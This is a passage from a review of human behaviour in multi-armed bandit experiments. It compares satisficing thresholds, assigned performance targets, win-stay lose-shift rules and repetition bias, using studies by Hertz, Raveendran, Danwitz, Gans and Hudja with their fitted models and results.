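The best model of the choices contained a threshold, T, although it was not the satisficing model. Hertz and colleagues call T an acceptability threshold, but they also describe it as what a player expects from the game. These are different, because a player may expect 35 points from the other door and still not find 35 points acceptable.

Reward-T behaves much like the threshold model of Zid and colleagues. With a learning rate of 0.56, the unchosen door's value moves more than 90% of the way to T in three trials. A player who has opened the same door several times therefore compares its value with a number very close to T, and the chance of staying follows nearly the same formula as in their model, with T in place of ρ. This raises the same doubt about whether the threshold is a standard or a guess at the rewards from the alternatives.

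The fitted values of T in Reward-T suggest that it reflects a guess about the value of the other door rather than an aspiration level. T averaged 0.33 (33 points) in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second, close to the bad door's average of 35 points. Most people chose the good door most of the time, so the other door was usually the bad one. An aspiration level of 33 points would be too low to explain why people left the bad door. With the average fitted parameters, a player who valued the current door at 35 points would stay 54% of the time.

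The SSAT models support the same conclusion. When T was only the standard for payoffs, it averaged 0.52 in the first experiment, about halfway between the two doors. When T was also the target of the drift, it averaged 0.35. The two roles seem to require different values, although adding the drift may have changed the effects that the other parameters captured. Hertz and colleagues did not test a model with separate values for the two roles.

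Reward-T and SSAT-T gave almost interchangeable estimates of each person's T (R² = 0.89 in the first experiment). The researchers took this as a sign that choice and confidence may share a mechanism. But the two models contain the same drift equation and were fitted to the same choices, so some agreement was likely.

Forgetting could also explain the drift. Someone who has not opened a door for a while may forget what it paid and fall back on a default. *Reinforcement Learning With Parsimonious Computation and a Forgetting Process* uses this idea to explain choices in a two-step learning task. Models with the default fixed at 0.5 had the best AIC. This is close to the 0.46 that choosing at random would have earned on average, so the default looks like a reasonable expectation for an option the player no longer remembers well. *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI*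 uses the same equation as Hertz and colleagues, but with separate rates for forgetting and learning.

*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) describes computer-generated models of people playing a four-armed bandit. In these models, the values of unchosen arms drift towards a moving target, an average of recent rewards, so a good reward from one arm raises the values of all the others. That average could be an estimate of the other arms' rewards. It could also be an aspiration level, since Simon expected aspiration levels to rise when good options are easy to find.

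An experimenter could separate these readings by also showing what the unchosen door would have paid on each trial. Players would then not need a default, and any drift caused by forgetting or guesswork should disappear. A real aspiration level should still affect when they leave a door.

### Satisfaction and sufficiency

Reverdy and colleagues separate two standards, satisfaction and sufficiency, that a single threshold tends to merge. An arm is satisfying if its average payoff is at least M. The player never knows an arm's true average, so an arm is sufficing if the probability that it is satisfying is greater than 1 − δ, given the player's current beliefs. A player with δ = 0.05 wants to be more than 95% sure that an arm is satisfying.

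Combining the two standards gives four objectives, which the table shows with their original names.

| | Wants to be certain (δ = 0) | Wants to be sure enough (δ above 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the best arm reaches M | Standard bandit | δ-sufficing |
| At least two arms reach M | Satisfaction-in-mean-reward | (M, δ)-satisficing |

The choice of δ decides whether exploration ever ends, because no finite number of payoffs can provide certainty. (How well algorithms with these goals perform is a matter for the discussion of artificial learners.)

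Raising M changes which arms a player will accept, while lowering δ changes how long the player tests an arm before accepting it. Suppose a player wants an arm that averages at least 60 and is trying one whose payoffs have averaged 65 so far. If the player knows the standard deviation is 10 and starts with no expectations, 11 payoffs are enough to be 95% sure that the true average is at least 60. If the standard deviation is 25, the player needs 68. A player content to be 80% sure needs only 3 payoffs in the first case and 18 in the second.

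Four more objectives apply the scheme to single payoffs. A player is "happy" on a trial if the payoff is at least M, and an arm is satisfying if it makes the player happy with a probability of at least Π. For normally distributed payoffs, the formula at the start of this section gives this probability, and Π is the second standard that a strict satisficer would need. Reverdy and colleagues suggest that averages matter when many small rewards add up, as when an animal needs a certain amount of food each day, and that single payoffs matter when each one has to be enough alone. The two versions can favour different arms. In one of their simulations, the arm most likely to make the player happy averaged 3 points and passed the threshold 84% of the time, while the arm with the highest average, 4 points, passed it only 75% of the time.

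In this scheme, the SSAT model describes a player who picks the arm most likely to satisfy them. The model has no Π, so the player never finds an arm good enough to stop comparing. It also has no δ, so the number of payoffs used to estimate an arm's value doesn't affect the choice.

Reverdy and colleagues left open which of their objectives best describes people, and no later experiment seems to have compared these objectives on human choices in a bandit task. The closest study is *Human motor learning dynamics in high-dimensional tasks* (Kamboj, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2024), in which people learned to steer a cursor with their finger movements. Kamboj and colleagues fitted a model to six people and examined satisficing by varying the model's parameters in simulations, so they did not test the bandit objectives.

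The experiments of Hertz and colleagues could not distinguish satisficers from maximizers, because only one door at a time was clearly good. A player with a threshold of 50 and a player looking for the highest average would both want that door in every main block. A test of satisfaction needs some blocks in which both doors average well above the threshold, so that a satisficer would stay with whichever door they tried first. To test sufficiency, an experimenter could keep the averages the same, change the variance, and count how many times people try a door before they settle on it.

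## What happens when people are given a higher or lower target

Thresholds inferred from people's choices are hard to interpret, so some experimenters set the target themselves. They tell some people to aim for a high score and others for a moderate one, then compare how the two groups explore. People may ignore an assigned target, but if the groups behave differently, the target is the likely cause.

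### Why a higher target could mean more search or less

If people stop searching once an option reaches their target, as Simon's satisficer does with an aspiration level, a higher target should make them search longer, because fewer options reach it. In 1963, Richard Cyert and James March similarly predicted that company managers would look for new options when results fell short of their aspirations and carry on as before when results exceeded them.

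In *How Do Performance Goals Influence Exploration-Exploitation Choices?*, Raveendran, Srikanth and colleagues (2023) argued that a higher target can instead reduce exploration. In their account, people use a target to sort payoffs into successes and failures, a role Simon also gave to aspiration levels. With a high target, nearly every payoff from a bad arm counts as a failure, so people soon give up on it, whereas with a moderate target the arm sometimes succeeds and people keep going back to it. An unsigned manuscript, *Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation*, appears to be an earlier version of the paper and contains the example and the four experiments described here.

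In the example, the better of two arms pays an amount drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 1.5, and the worse arm pays an amount drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. One player has a target of 1, the better arm's average. The better arm reaches this target half the time, and the worse arm never does. Another player has a target of 0.75, midway between the two arms' averages, which the better arm reaches 75% of the time and the worse arm 25% of the time. Each player tries both arms equally often, counts how many times each arm reached the target, and then picks the arm with the higher count, choosing at random if they tie.

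After two tries of each arm, the player with the high target picks the worse arm only if the better arm has failed twice (a 25% chance) and the random choice then falls on the worse arm (50%), a combined chance of 12.5%. For the player with the moderate target, the worse arm has more successes 5.1% of the time and the arms tie 21.1% of the time. This player picks the worse arm in the first case and in half of the ties, which makes 15.6% in total. The difference between the players grows with more tries.

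| Tries of each arm | Chance of picking the worse arm, target of 1 | Chance of picking the worse arm, target of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 15.6% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| 6 | 0.8% | 3.4% |

A target of 1 has an advantage because of where it falls relative to the payoffs. A target of 0.5 works equally well after two tries, because the better arm always meets it and the worse arm meets it half the time. A target of 1.25 raises the chance of picking the worse arm to 28%, and neither arm ever meets a target of 1.5, so the player can only guess.

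The example also assumes that players forget how large each payoff was. A player with no target who tried each arm twice and compared the average payoffs would pick the worse arm only 4% of the time. If people took the full size of every payoff into account, a target would lower the value of each arm by the same amount and could not change which one looked better. Raveendran and colleagues' account therefore depends on people treating a payoff just below the target as much worse than one just above it.

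### Three arms and two targets

In the experiments, each participant played a research manager who invested in one of three product platforms in each of 50 rounds. The platforms paid an average of $25, $20 and $15 in virtual money, and each payoff could be up to $10 above or below its platform's average. The experimenters told some participants that the previous manager had earned $1,250, or $25 a round, and told the others $1,000, or $20 a round. They asked everyone to beat the previous manager's total. Participants got no reward for beating this target, but the five highest scorers each won a $10 gift certificate, so everyone had some reason to maximize.

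The $25 target equalled the best arm's average, and the three arms reached it about 55%, 30% and 5% of the time. They reached the $20 target about 80%, 55% and 30% of the time.

In the first study, 193 people recruited online played with payoffs that stayed the same throughout. Those with the high target chose the best arm 29.1 times on average and the worst arm 7.9 times, compared with 26.3 and 9.9 times for those with the moderate target (p < 0.001 for both differences). The high-target group also earned slightly more, $1,108 against $1,083.

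These results are hard to reconcile with people using the target as a stopping rule. The high-target group's average score was more than two standard deviations below $1,250, so hardly any of them can have reached it, while most people in the moderate group must have passed $1,000. Yet the high-target group concentrated more on one arm, whereas under a stopping rule they would have searched more than the moderate group.

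The researchers measured exploitation by how often people chose the truly best arm. By this measure, a satisficer in the moderate group who settled on the $20 arm would count as exploring in every round. But settling can explain only a small part of the difference between the groups, because the $20 arm received 13.0 choices in the high-target group and 13.8 in the moderate group. Most of the high-target group's extra choices of the best arm replaced choices of the $15 arm, which met neither target.

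To check their explanation, the researchers measured how strongly people responded to past payoffs. For each dollar more that the best arm had paid than the worst so far, the odds of choosing the best arm rose by about 5% in the high-target group and 2% in the moderate group. The two groups responded about equally to the gap between the best and middle arms. This is the pattern we would expect if people code payoffs as successes or failures, because under the high target the worst arm looks like a consistent failure while the other two have mixed records.

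Effort is another possible explanation. Research on goal setting has long found that challenging goals make people work harder, and a player who pays closer attention would respond more to differences in payoffs. The gap between the best and worst arms is the largest and easiest to notice, so extra attention might affect choices between those arms first. People explored less with the high target than with the moderate one, but because the experiments had no group without a target, we can't tell whether the high target reduced exploration or the moderate one increased it.

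### What happened when the payoffs changed

In the other three studies, the payoffs changed after round 30. The experimenters had told participants that this could happen, but not when. In the second and third studies, the worst arm became the best and the other two each dropped by $5, giving averages of $20, $15 and $25. In the fourth, the worst arm rose to $30 and the others stayed the same. The table shows how many of 20 choices went to the new best arm. Choosing at random would give 6.7.

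| Study | Participants | Rounds | High target | Moderate target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 31–50 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 73 | 31–50 | 4.1 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 73 | 61–80 | 13.8 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 77 | 31–50 | 3.3 | 8.1 |

Before the change, the high-target groups again chose the best arm more often. Afterwards they were slower to find the new best arm, and they earned 2% to 4% less than the moderate groups over the next 20 rounds. In the third study, which continued to round 80, they eventually chose the new best arm more often than the moderate group.

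The second and third studies also test the stopping rule. The old best arm's average fell to $20, which was below the high target but equal to the moderate one. People who used the target to judge whether an arm was good enough should have left it sooner with the high target. In the third study, the high-target group instead chose the old best arm 11.5 times in the 20 rounds after the change, compared with 7.2 times for the moderate group. This fits the idea that the high target had firmly convinced them that the worst arm was not worth trying.

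In the fourth study, the old best arm still gave as much reward as before, so a satisficer with either target could have stayed with it. But the people with the moderate target, who should have been easier to satisfy, were the ones who found the better arm.

*Modest Goals Let Workers Adapt to Market Change* (Danelski, 2024), a university news article, quotes Raveendran advising managers that moderate goals are better for getting employees to try new options and higher goals are better for finding a good solution fast. The experiments support this advice for a choice among three options that people can try many times. They provide less evidence about work in which employees have to find the options first.

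### The same target in poorer and richer environments

In a 2026 conference poster, *Impact of the Aspiration Level in Exploration Scenarios*, Danwitz and von Helversen reported a result closer to the stopping-rule prediction. Participants played several rounds of a bandit task. The instructions always gave the same number of points as a good result, but the arms gave more points in some rounds than in others, so the target was hard, medium or easy to reach. People switched arms significantly more when the target was hard, and performed best when it was of medium difficulty. The researchers also fitted learning models, and concluded that people had changed how they explored.

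This design resembles the test of satisficing that raises or lowers every arm's payoffs together. A satisficer with a fixed aspiration level would switch more in the poor environment, as Danwitz and von Helversen's participants did. Models that only compare the arms do not by themselves predict this difference.

However, an earlier experiment by the same group found a similar effect without giving people any target. Danwitz, Hosch and von Helversen (2024), in *Framing the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-Off*, had 70 people choose among ten boxes online and analysed the data from 62 participants. Each person played six blocks of 70 choices. The boxes' averages clustered around 50 points in two blocks, around 0 in two others and around −50 in the other two. Participants were told to collect as many points as possible and that some blocks would be better than others.

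People switched boxes more often in the blocks with losses than in the mixed blocks or the blocks with gains (p < 0.001 for both comparisons), and about equally often in the latter two (p = 0.36). Relative to each block's average payoff, they scored best in the mixed blocks and worst in the blocks with gains.

Loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, does not readily explain the extra switching. In the researchers' simulation, loss-averse players switched less when all the boxes lost points. The differences between the boxes mattered more to them, so they chose the least bad one more consistently.

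The researchers offered another explanation, based on what people expected from untried boxes. Their fitted model included each person's initial expectation for a box, and these expectations were too low in the blocks with gains and too high in the blocks with losses. Simulated players whose expectations were wrong by 15 points in these directions made choices with the same main features as the human ones.

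A single choice shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a player has no aspiration level and compares all ten boxes, and the first box they choose pays exactly the block's average. In a block with gains, a player who expected 35 points gets 50 and raises the estimate for this box to 42.5, 7.5 points above the estimate for every other box. In a block with losses, a player who expected −35 gets −50, and this box now looks 7.5 points worse than the others. With the simulation's settings, softmax gives a 51% chance of choosing the same box again in the block with gains and a 1% chance in the block with losses. If the player's expectations were correct, the chance would be 10% in either block.

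Danwitz and colleagues describe the same idea in terms of aspiration levels. A person who keeps a medium aspiration level in a surprisingly rich environment effectively has a low one. But their simulation contains only an expectation about unchosen boxes, so it is ambiguous in the same way as the thresholds in the models of Zid and colleagues and of Hertz and colleagues. Expectations also can't be the whole explanation, because mistaken expectations alone would not explain why people who were more loss-averse in a separate gambling task increased their switching more in the blocks with losses than in those with gains (r = 0.31).

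An experimenter could tell an expectation from an aspiration level by looking at what people do after they have tried every box. By then they have seen what the boxes pay, so mistaken initial expectations should no longer cause much switching. Someone whose aspiration level is higher than any box's payoff would still be dissatisfied and keep switching.

The 2026 poster has the same problem, because Danwitz and von Helversen changed the environment and kept the target constant. Their participants may have switched more because they were missing the target or because the arms were worse than they expected. The 2024 experiment suggests that poor payoffs alone can increase switching.

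### How both results could be right

Raveendran and colleagues raised the target and found less exploration, while Danwitz and von Helversen made a fixed target harder to reach and found more switching. The two-arm example suggests that both results can be true. Raising the target from 0.75 to 1 makes the arms easier to tell apart, but raising it further makes them harder to tell apart, because the better arm also begins to miss the target.

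Raveendran and colleagues set their high target at the best arm's average, so that arm still succeeded about half the time. But in a poor environment, a fixed target may be above what any arm usually pays. A player who codes payoffs as successes and failures would then see almost only failures and keep switching. In a rich environment, the same player would see almost only successes, and so would have little reason to switch but would also learn little about which arm was best. This would produce the most switching when the target was hard and the best performance when it was medium, as Danwitz and von Helversen found. The *Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation* manuscript similarly cautions that its conclusions may not hold for targets above every available option or so low that every option meets them.

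The experiments also measured exploration differently. Raveendran and colleagues counted choices of the best and worst arms, while Danwitz and von Helversen counted switches. A player who alternates between the two best of three arms switches constantly but never chooses the worst one. Raveendran and colleagues would count every choice as exploration if a player settled on the worst arm, even though that player never switches.

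The number of unfamiliar options may also matter. With only three arms, people try them all within a few rounds, and after that they can explore only by returning to an arm that has already disappointed them. Raveendran and colleagues call this a learning task, and contrast their results with earlier studies of search tasks, in which challenging goals made performance worse. In the restaurant and card experiments, there was always a new option to try, and a person with a higher threshold would have kept looking longer. A high target could therefore make people search longer for new options and drop poor ones they already know sooner.

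A peer's performance can also set a standard. In *How Mixed Performance Feedback Shapes Exploration*, Lauenstein, Newark and Baumann (2025) told people how well a peer had done. Those who learned of a high-performing peer explored more than those who learned of a low-performing one, which supports the stopping-rule prediction. However, people with a strong tendency to see themselves in a flattering light explored about as little as those who had learned of a low-performing peer. Lauenstein and colleagues explain that a person who is doing better than before but still worse than the peer can read this as success or failure. People evidently have some choice about what counts as a failure, whereas Raveendran and colleagues' account assumes that the experimenter's target determines it.

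Raveendran and colleagues also presented their target as another person's result, the previous manager's earnings, but found the opposite effect, so the way a target is presented cannot explain the difference by itself. *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations* (Denrell, 2025) shows mathematically that the best target level depends on how the target is defined. In more uncertain environments, a target for an absolute score should be lower, while a target for beating a certain number of competitors should be higher. A target relative to the average should always be above average. These results concern the targets people ought to have, but they are a reason not to treat a points total and a peer's score as the same kind of standard.

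An experiment could settle the disagreement most directly by varying both the target and the environment, including a group with no target, and measuring how often people switch arms and how often they choose the best one. If people use a target as a stopping rule, their switching should depend on the gap between the target and the payoffs, whichever one the experimenter changes. If switching changes only with the environment, people's expectations about the payoffs are the more likely cause.

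### Goals for the total score

A target for the average payoff per round gives players a standard for judging each arm, but a goal for the total score can require a different strategy. Suppose two arms both average 4 points, one with a standard deviation of 2.5 and the other with 11, and a player has ten choices left. If payoffs follow a bell curve and the player needs 60 more points, the chance of reaching the goal is less than 1% with the steady arm and about 28% with the variable arm. If the player needs only 20, the chance is 99% with the steady arm and 72% with the variable arm. A player who cares only about reaching the goal should therefore choose the variable arm when far from it and the steady arm when close.

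*Getting what you came for*, an unsigned online analysis that does not seem to have appeared in a journal, describes an experiment with 410 people. One group had a goal of 100 points in each game and the other had none. When the arms had equal averages, a typical person below 100 points chose the variable arm about 39% of the time with a goal and 36% without one, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049). Above 100 points, the figures were 19% and 39%, so people with a goal became much more cautious after reaching it. The source makes this weak evidence, but the pattern is what one would expect from people who wanted to keep what they had and cared less about earning more.

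*Prospect Theory and Optimal Risky Choices with Goals*, a 2020 conference paper, studies a similar problem, in which people made risky choices and had to reach a minimum number of points. Their choices came close to the optimal solution, which can differ from always picking the option with the highest expected payoff. The researchers then tried a simpler model based on prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The version whose reference point moved with the distance to the goal described 63% of the participants best.

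People who play this way are satisficers in their goal, because they want only to reach the target, but they do not search by satisficing. They still compare the options by how likely each is to get them to the target. If the experimenter pays only for reaching the target, a maximizer would make the same choices, so an experiment must pay for extra points to show that people do not want them.

### Asking people about their own standards

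Psychologists also use questionnaires to measure whether someone is generally a maximizer or a satisficer, asking, for example, how much they agree that they never settle for second best. Danwitz and von Helversen gave their participants such a questionnaire and expected maximizers to switch more. They found no relation between the answers and how much people switched, or how much their switching changed from one environment to another, and concluded that the situation matters more than the trait.

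People may still have lasting standards. Witte and colleagues also found no clear link between exploration and self-reports, although people's switching was fairly stable. People may answer self-report questions with major decisions in mind, such as buying a house or choosing a job, and not apply the same standards to points in a game. The card players' stated thresholds, too, moved in the opposite direction from the ones their choices implied.

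Hausmann and Läge (2008), in *Sequential evidence accumulation in decision making*, tested a personal standard for confidence instead of payoffs. Participants bet on horse races and could look up information before deciding. The researchers measured how confident each person wanted to be before betting. This level predicted when that person stopped looking up information better than a rule of stopping at the first good reason did. The experiment was not a bandit task, because looking up information was separate from earning money. The confidence standard resembles the δ in Reverdy and colleagues' scheme, which sets how sure a player must be that an arm is satisfying.

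A similar test for bandit tasks would be to ask people beforehand what average payoff they would accept, then see whether they stop exploring when an arm reaches it. In the card experiment, players stated their thresholds only after the last game.

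## Win-stay lose-shift and the habit of repeating a choice

In many bandit tasks an arm pays either one point or nothing. If a player judges an arm only by its latest payoff, almost any aspiration level leads to the same behaviour. Whether the level is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, a payoff of 1 is good enough and a payoff of 0 is not, so the player stays after a win and switches after a miss. Win-stay lose-shift is therefore a satisficing rule with a memory of one trial. It was the best model for about half of the players in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, so it matters whether people really follow it.

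The main alternative to the satisficing explanation is repetition bias. Someone who tends to repeat their last choice will also stay with one arm for long stretches, even without a standard for how much reward is enough.

### Aspiration levels over one trial and over several

The threshold model of Zid and colleagues becomes win-stay lose-shift when its learning rate is 1, because the value of the current arm is then the last payoff. The chance of staying is 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (1 − ρ))) after a win and 1 / (1 + exp(β × ρ)) after a miss. If the threshold ρ lies between 0 and 1 and β is large, the player nearly always stays after a win and switches after a miss. With a smaller β, the rule becomes probabilistic, and the player switches more often after misses than after wins.

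Gans, Knox and Croson (2007), in *Simple Models of Discrete Choice and Their Performance in Bandit Experiments*, tested versions of win-stay lose-shift with a longer memory, which they called "hot hand" rules after the belief that a basketball player who has just scored is likely to score again. A hot-hand-5 player leaves an arm after five misses in a row, and hot-hand-1 is win-stay lose-shift. These are satisficing rules too. If a win counts as 1 and a miss as 0, an arm with at least one win in its last five tries has averaged at least 0.2, so a hot-hand-5 player acts as if their aspiration level for that average were above 0 but no higher than 0.2. The exact aspiration level for a single payoff affects the player's choices only when payoffs vary in size, because it can then serve as the threshold that sorts them into wins and losses.

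Suppose again that one arm gives a point 80% of the time and another 60%. A strict win-stay lose-shift player averages five choices in a row on the better arm and two and a half on the worse one. They spend two-thirds of their choices on the better arm and earn about 73 points per 100 trials, compared with 70 for choosing at random and 80 for always choosing the better arm. The rule does poorly because the player leaves an arm after every miss, however good its record.

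Staying after a win is weak evidence of satisficing. When success rates are fixed, a win can only raise the player's estimate of an arm, so an ideal maximizer never leaves after a win either. Misses are more informative, because a maximizer will stay after a miss if the arm has a good record, while a satisficer who considers only the last trial will leave. In the first experiment of Zid and colleagues, people stayed after most misses, and every player broke the strict win-stay lose-shift rule at least 5% of the time. A one-parameter version of the rule fit far worse than the threshold model, which uses more than one past payoff (AIC 84,740 versus 47,675).

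### Long runs without an aspiration level

Suppose a person ignores payoffs and repeats their last choice 90% of the time. Their runs on one arm will average ten choices, and about 5% of the runs will last 30 or more. Judged by run lengths alone, this person would look easily satisfied.

In real people a habit probably builds up with use, and modellers describe this with a "choice kernel", K, which each arm has alongside its value. *Social aloofness is associated with non-social explore-exploit decisions*, a study that used a restless bandit, gives the usual updating rule:

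K(new) = K(old) + α_c × (a − K(old))

Here a is 1 for the arm the person has just chosen and 0 for every other arm, and α_c sets how quickly the habit grows and fades. The rule has the same form as the delta rule for values but does not use payoffs. The softmax formula then adds a weighted K to the value term.

With α_c = 0.3, five choices of arm A in a row raise its K from 0 to 0.83. If the weight is 3 and the two arms have equal values, the person will choose A again 92% of the time. With β = 6, arm B would have to look 0.42 points better than A for the person to be equally likely to choose either arm. So a person can compare the arms on every trial and still keep choosing the worse one.

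Satisficing and habit can both produce runs of the same choice, but the runs should end differently. A satisficer switches when the payoffs are disappointing, while the timing of a strongly habitual person's switches depends less on the payoffs. Run lengths cannot show this difference, and other things also lengthen runs. In the restaurant experiment, for example, people's thresholds shifted from one sequence to the next, which made them look repetitive within each sequence.

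### Never switching beat the hot-hand rules

Gans and colleagues had students choose between two decks of cards online and earn 10 cents per win. The decks' success rates were 15% and 40% in one session, 40% and 40% in another, and 40% and 65% in a third, and they stayed fixed within each session. The sessions lasted 95 to 135 trials, and players knew that each trial had a 1% chance of being the last. Before each session they learned that each deck had paid on two of three earlier draws.

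The researchers fitted each model to the 347 choices of each of 195 people, with softmax noise, and added up the BIC scores.

| Model | Total BIC |
|---|---|
| Never switch | 61,659 |
| Hot-hand-5 | 66,900 |
| Delta rule, comparing the decks | 69,018 |
| Hot-hand-3 | 75,137 |
| "Simple" model | 76,776 |
| Ideal maximizer | 83,236 |
| Hot-hand-1 (win-stay lose-shift) | 92,745 |

Strict win-stay lose-shift scored barely better than guessing on every trial, which would score about 93,800. When both decks rewarded 40% of choices, the rule would produce runs averaging 1.7 choices of the same deck, but people's runs averaged 7.6.

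Hot-hand-5 did much better, fitting best for 86 of the 195 people when Gans and colleagues compared models person by person. The shorter hot-hand rules fit best for another 20. But the fit kept improving as the rule required more misses before switching, so the researchers also tried a rule that never recommends switching, and it beat all the others. Because the fitting allows for errors at a constant rate, this rule describes a pure repetition bias, in which someone repeats the last choice with a fixed probability whatever the outcome. Gans and colleagues concluded that the success of hot-hand-5 was largely an artefact of people's long runs of the same choice.

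Hot-hand-3 supports their conclusion. Leaving a 40% deck after three straight misses gives runs of about nine choices, which is close to what people did. Yet the rule scored far worse than never switching, so people must often have switched when it required staying, or stayed when it required switching.

Gans and colleagues linked the "Simple" model to satisficing. The player keeps a tally for each deck, adding 1 for a win and subtracting a penalty d for a miss, and picks the deck with the higher tally. The aspiration level is d / (1 + d), which is 50% when d is 1. At that level, the tally of a 65% deck tends to rise and the player tends to stay with it, while the tally of a 40% deck tends to fall until the player leaves. This model was best for only 18 people. They do seem to have settled on a deck, since the final runs of their three sessions made up 42% of their choices on average, compared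 with less than a quarter for the hot-hand-5 group. But the model still compares two tallies, and Gans and colleagues note that it also describes a short-sighted maximizer who sorts decks into good and bad.

The sample may also have had too few satisficers. Gans and colleagues excluded 32 people who finished the experiment because, in at least one session, their only run on a deck was still going when the session ended. This rule would have excluded someone who tried one deck, moved to the other and stayed there. The 32 excluded people won about as much as everyone else.

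### Thirty games per person

Hudja and Woods (2025), in *Strategies in the multi-armed bandit*, ran a similar comparison with more kinds of game and more models. They recruited 215 American college students online and gave each of them 30 bandit problems. Players drew tickets from boxes, and a red ticket was worth 50 cents. Players knew that the computer chose each box's share of red tickets at the start of each problem, with every share from 0 to 100% equally likely. The screen showed how many red and blue tickets the player had drawn from each box.

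Each person played one of four versions, which had either two or three boxes and either a known or a random end. In the known-end versions, every problem lasted 25 choices. In the others, each choice had a 4% chance of being the last, which also gives 25 choices on average.

Players picked the best box 59% to 73% of the time, about ten percentage points less often than an ideal player. When the boxes' expected payoffs differed, they chose a box with less than the highest expected payoff on 18% to 30% of trials, compared with 3% to 6% for an ideal player. They seldom seemed to be looking for information. When two boxes had equal expected payoffs and the player had last chosen the better-known one, they switched to the less-known box less than 20% of the time. Directed exploration predicts the opposite, but a habit of repeating choices would produce this result if it were strong enough to outweigh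 an uncertainty bonus.

Switching rates depended on the last payoff and also on how far the problem had gone.

| Version | After a miss: choices 2–10 | After a miss: choices 11–25 | After a miss: later | After a win: choices 2–10 | After a win: choices 11–25 | After a win: later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxes, random end | 33% | 18% | 11% | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| Two boxes, 25 choices | 33% | 22% | – | 10% | 5% | – |
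| Three boxes, random end | 50% | 25% | 16% | 18% | 7% | 4% |
| Three boxes, 25 choices | 47% | 30% | – | 16% | 6% | – |

Over the whole two-box game with a random end, people switched after 21% of misses and 6% of wins, which is hard to reconcile with a one-trial satisficer. If one player had these rates, the threshold formula with a learning rate of 1 would give β = 1.43 and ρ = −0.93. An aspiration level below zero means that even a payoff of nothing is good enough. Raising ρ to 0.5 requires a habit that adds 2.04 to the log-odds of staying, and raising it to 0.9 requires one that adds 2.61. All of these combinations fit the two switching rates equally well, so the aspiration level cannot be inferred from the rates alone. The rates do show that the player needs either a habit or a longer memory.

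Hudja and Woods then fitted 14 strategies from earlier research to each person's choices and picked the one with the lowest BIC. Seven were deterministic strategies, which normally predict one box and treat any other choice as a lapse. When the researchers compared only these, the never-switch and hot-hand rules fit 63% of people best, much as in the data of Gans and colleagues. The other seven strategies gave each box a probability of being chosen. When the researchers compared all 14, the never-switch and hot-hand rules together fit only 15 of the 215 people best, and the "Simple" model fit none best.

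Probabilistic win-stay lose-shift was now the best model for 109 people (51%), followed by reinforcement learning (the delta rule with softmax, or a similar rule) for 66 (31%).

However, this rule says that a player's switching rate after a miss is the same on the fifth choice as on the twentieth, and it wasn't. Hudja and Woods checked the people they had classed as win-stay lose-shift players, and they too switched less as a problem went on. So the researchers added three strategies. One was win-stay lose-shift with switching rates that fall over time. The others were "biased" versions of strategies that compare the boxes. In the biased version of reinforcement learning, the chance of staying with box i is

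P(stay) = exp(λ × V(i)) / [exp(λ × V(i)) + sum over the other boxes j of exp(λ × (c + V(j)))]

V is a box's learned value, λ plays the same role as β, and c is zero or negative, which puts all the other boxes at a disadvantage. The "biased myopic" strategy replaces learned values with expected payoffs calculated from each box's whole record. It applies the same handicap and adds a bonus for a box that has just won. The table shows the share of people for whom each strategy was best, before and after the researchers added the new strategies.

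| Version | Before: win-stay lose-shift | Before: reinforcement learning | After: biased reinforcement learning | After: biased myopic | After: win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxes, random end | 54% | 28% | 31% | 43% | 2% |
| Two boxes, 25 choices | 51% | 28% | 49% | 32% | 6% |
| Three boxes, random end | 44% | 39% | 35% | 41% | 0% |
| Three boxes, 25 choices | 54% | 28% | 54% | 28% | 2% |

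Overall, the biased strategies were best for 168 people (78%) and ordinary win-stay lose-shift for 5. The version with falling switching rates was best for only 10, so letting the rates change over time did not make the rule competitive. BIC had favoured win-stay lose-shift because it has two parameters and biased reinforcement learning has four.

Hudja and Woods had designed the new strategies after seeing these data, which gave the strategies an unfair advantage. So in 2024 they ran a new experiment with 59 people, three boxes and 40 problems of 18 choices each. The biased strategies fit best for 43 of the 59 people, even when the comparison included two families of learning models from outside the bandit literature.

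In simulations with people's fitted strategies, reducing either the noise in their choices or their bias toward repeating a choice alone lowered the average payoff. The bias may help by keeping people from leaving a good box because of the noise. It also leads them to stay with a box that looks slightly worse than another, and so to learn more about it. Neither satisficing nor an uncertainty bonus describes this kind of exploration.

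### Why steady and drifting payoffs seem to disagree

Hudja and Woods found that most people are best described as comparing the options. Zid and colleagues found that people in restless bandits barely weigh the option they are not choosing. Both findings may be right for their own tasks, or the difference may come from the analysis.

People have more reason to compare options when payoffs stay fixed, because what they learned about a box ten choices ago is still true. In a restless bandit, it may be out of date. The experiment of Gans and colleagues, which had fixed payoffs, contains some evidence of comparison. If players judged each deck only by its own payoffs, their runs should be shorter on a 15% deck than on a 40% deck, so their average run would be shorter with one deck of each kind than with two 40% decks. In fact the average run was slightly longer with the unequal decks, at 8.6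 choices against 7.6, as one would expect if people could tell which deck was better. The difference is small, and the session with two equal decks was also the shortest, which may have reduced its average.

The same data are also weak evidence for an aspiration level. The average run grew from 8.6 choices with the 15% and 40% pair to 13.3 with the 40% and 65% pair. Both decks were 25 percentage points better in the second pair, so someone who only compared the decks should have switched about equally often in both sessions. But the players had heard that each deck had paid two times out of three, so the poorer pair may just have disappointed them more, as the blocks with losses seem to have done in the experiment of Danwitz and colleagues.

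Drift cannot explain the whole disagreement, because the decks in the first experiment of Zid and colleagues changed so slowly that old information stayed useful for a long time. They varied the speed of change in their third experiment, and the threshold model fitted better than the standard comparing model at all three speeds. People may also not treat fixed payoffs as fixed. Gans and colleagues found that the delta rule, which gives recent payoffs more weight, fitted their data better than models that count every payoff equally. They suggest that players who follow this rule do not believe the odds are constant.

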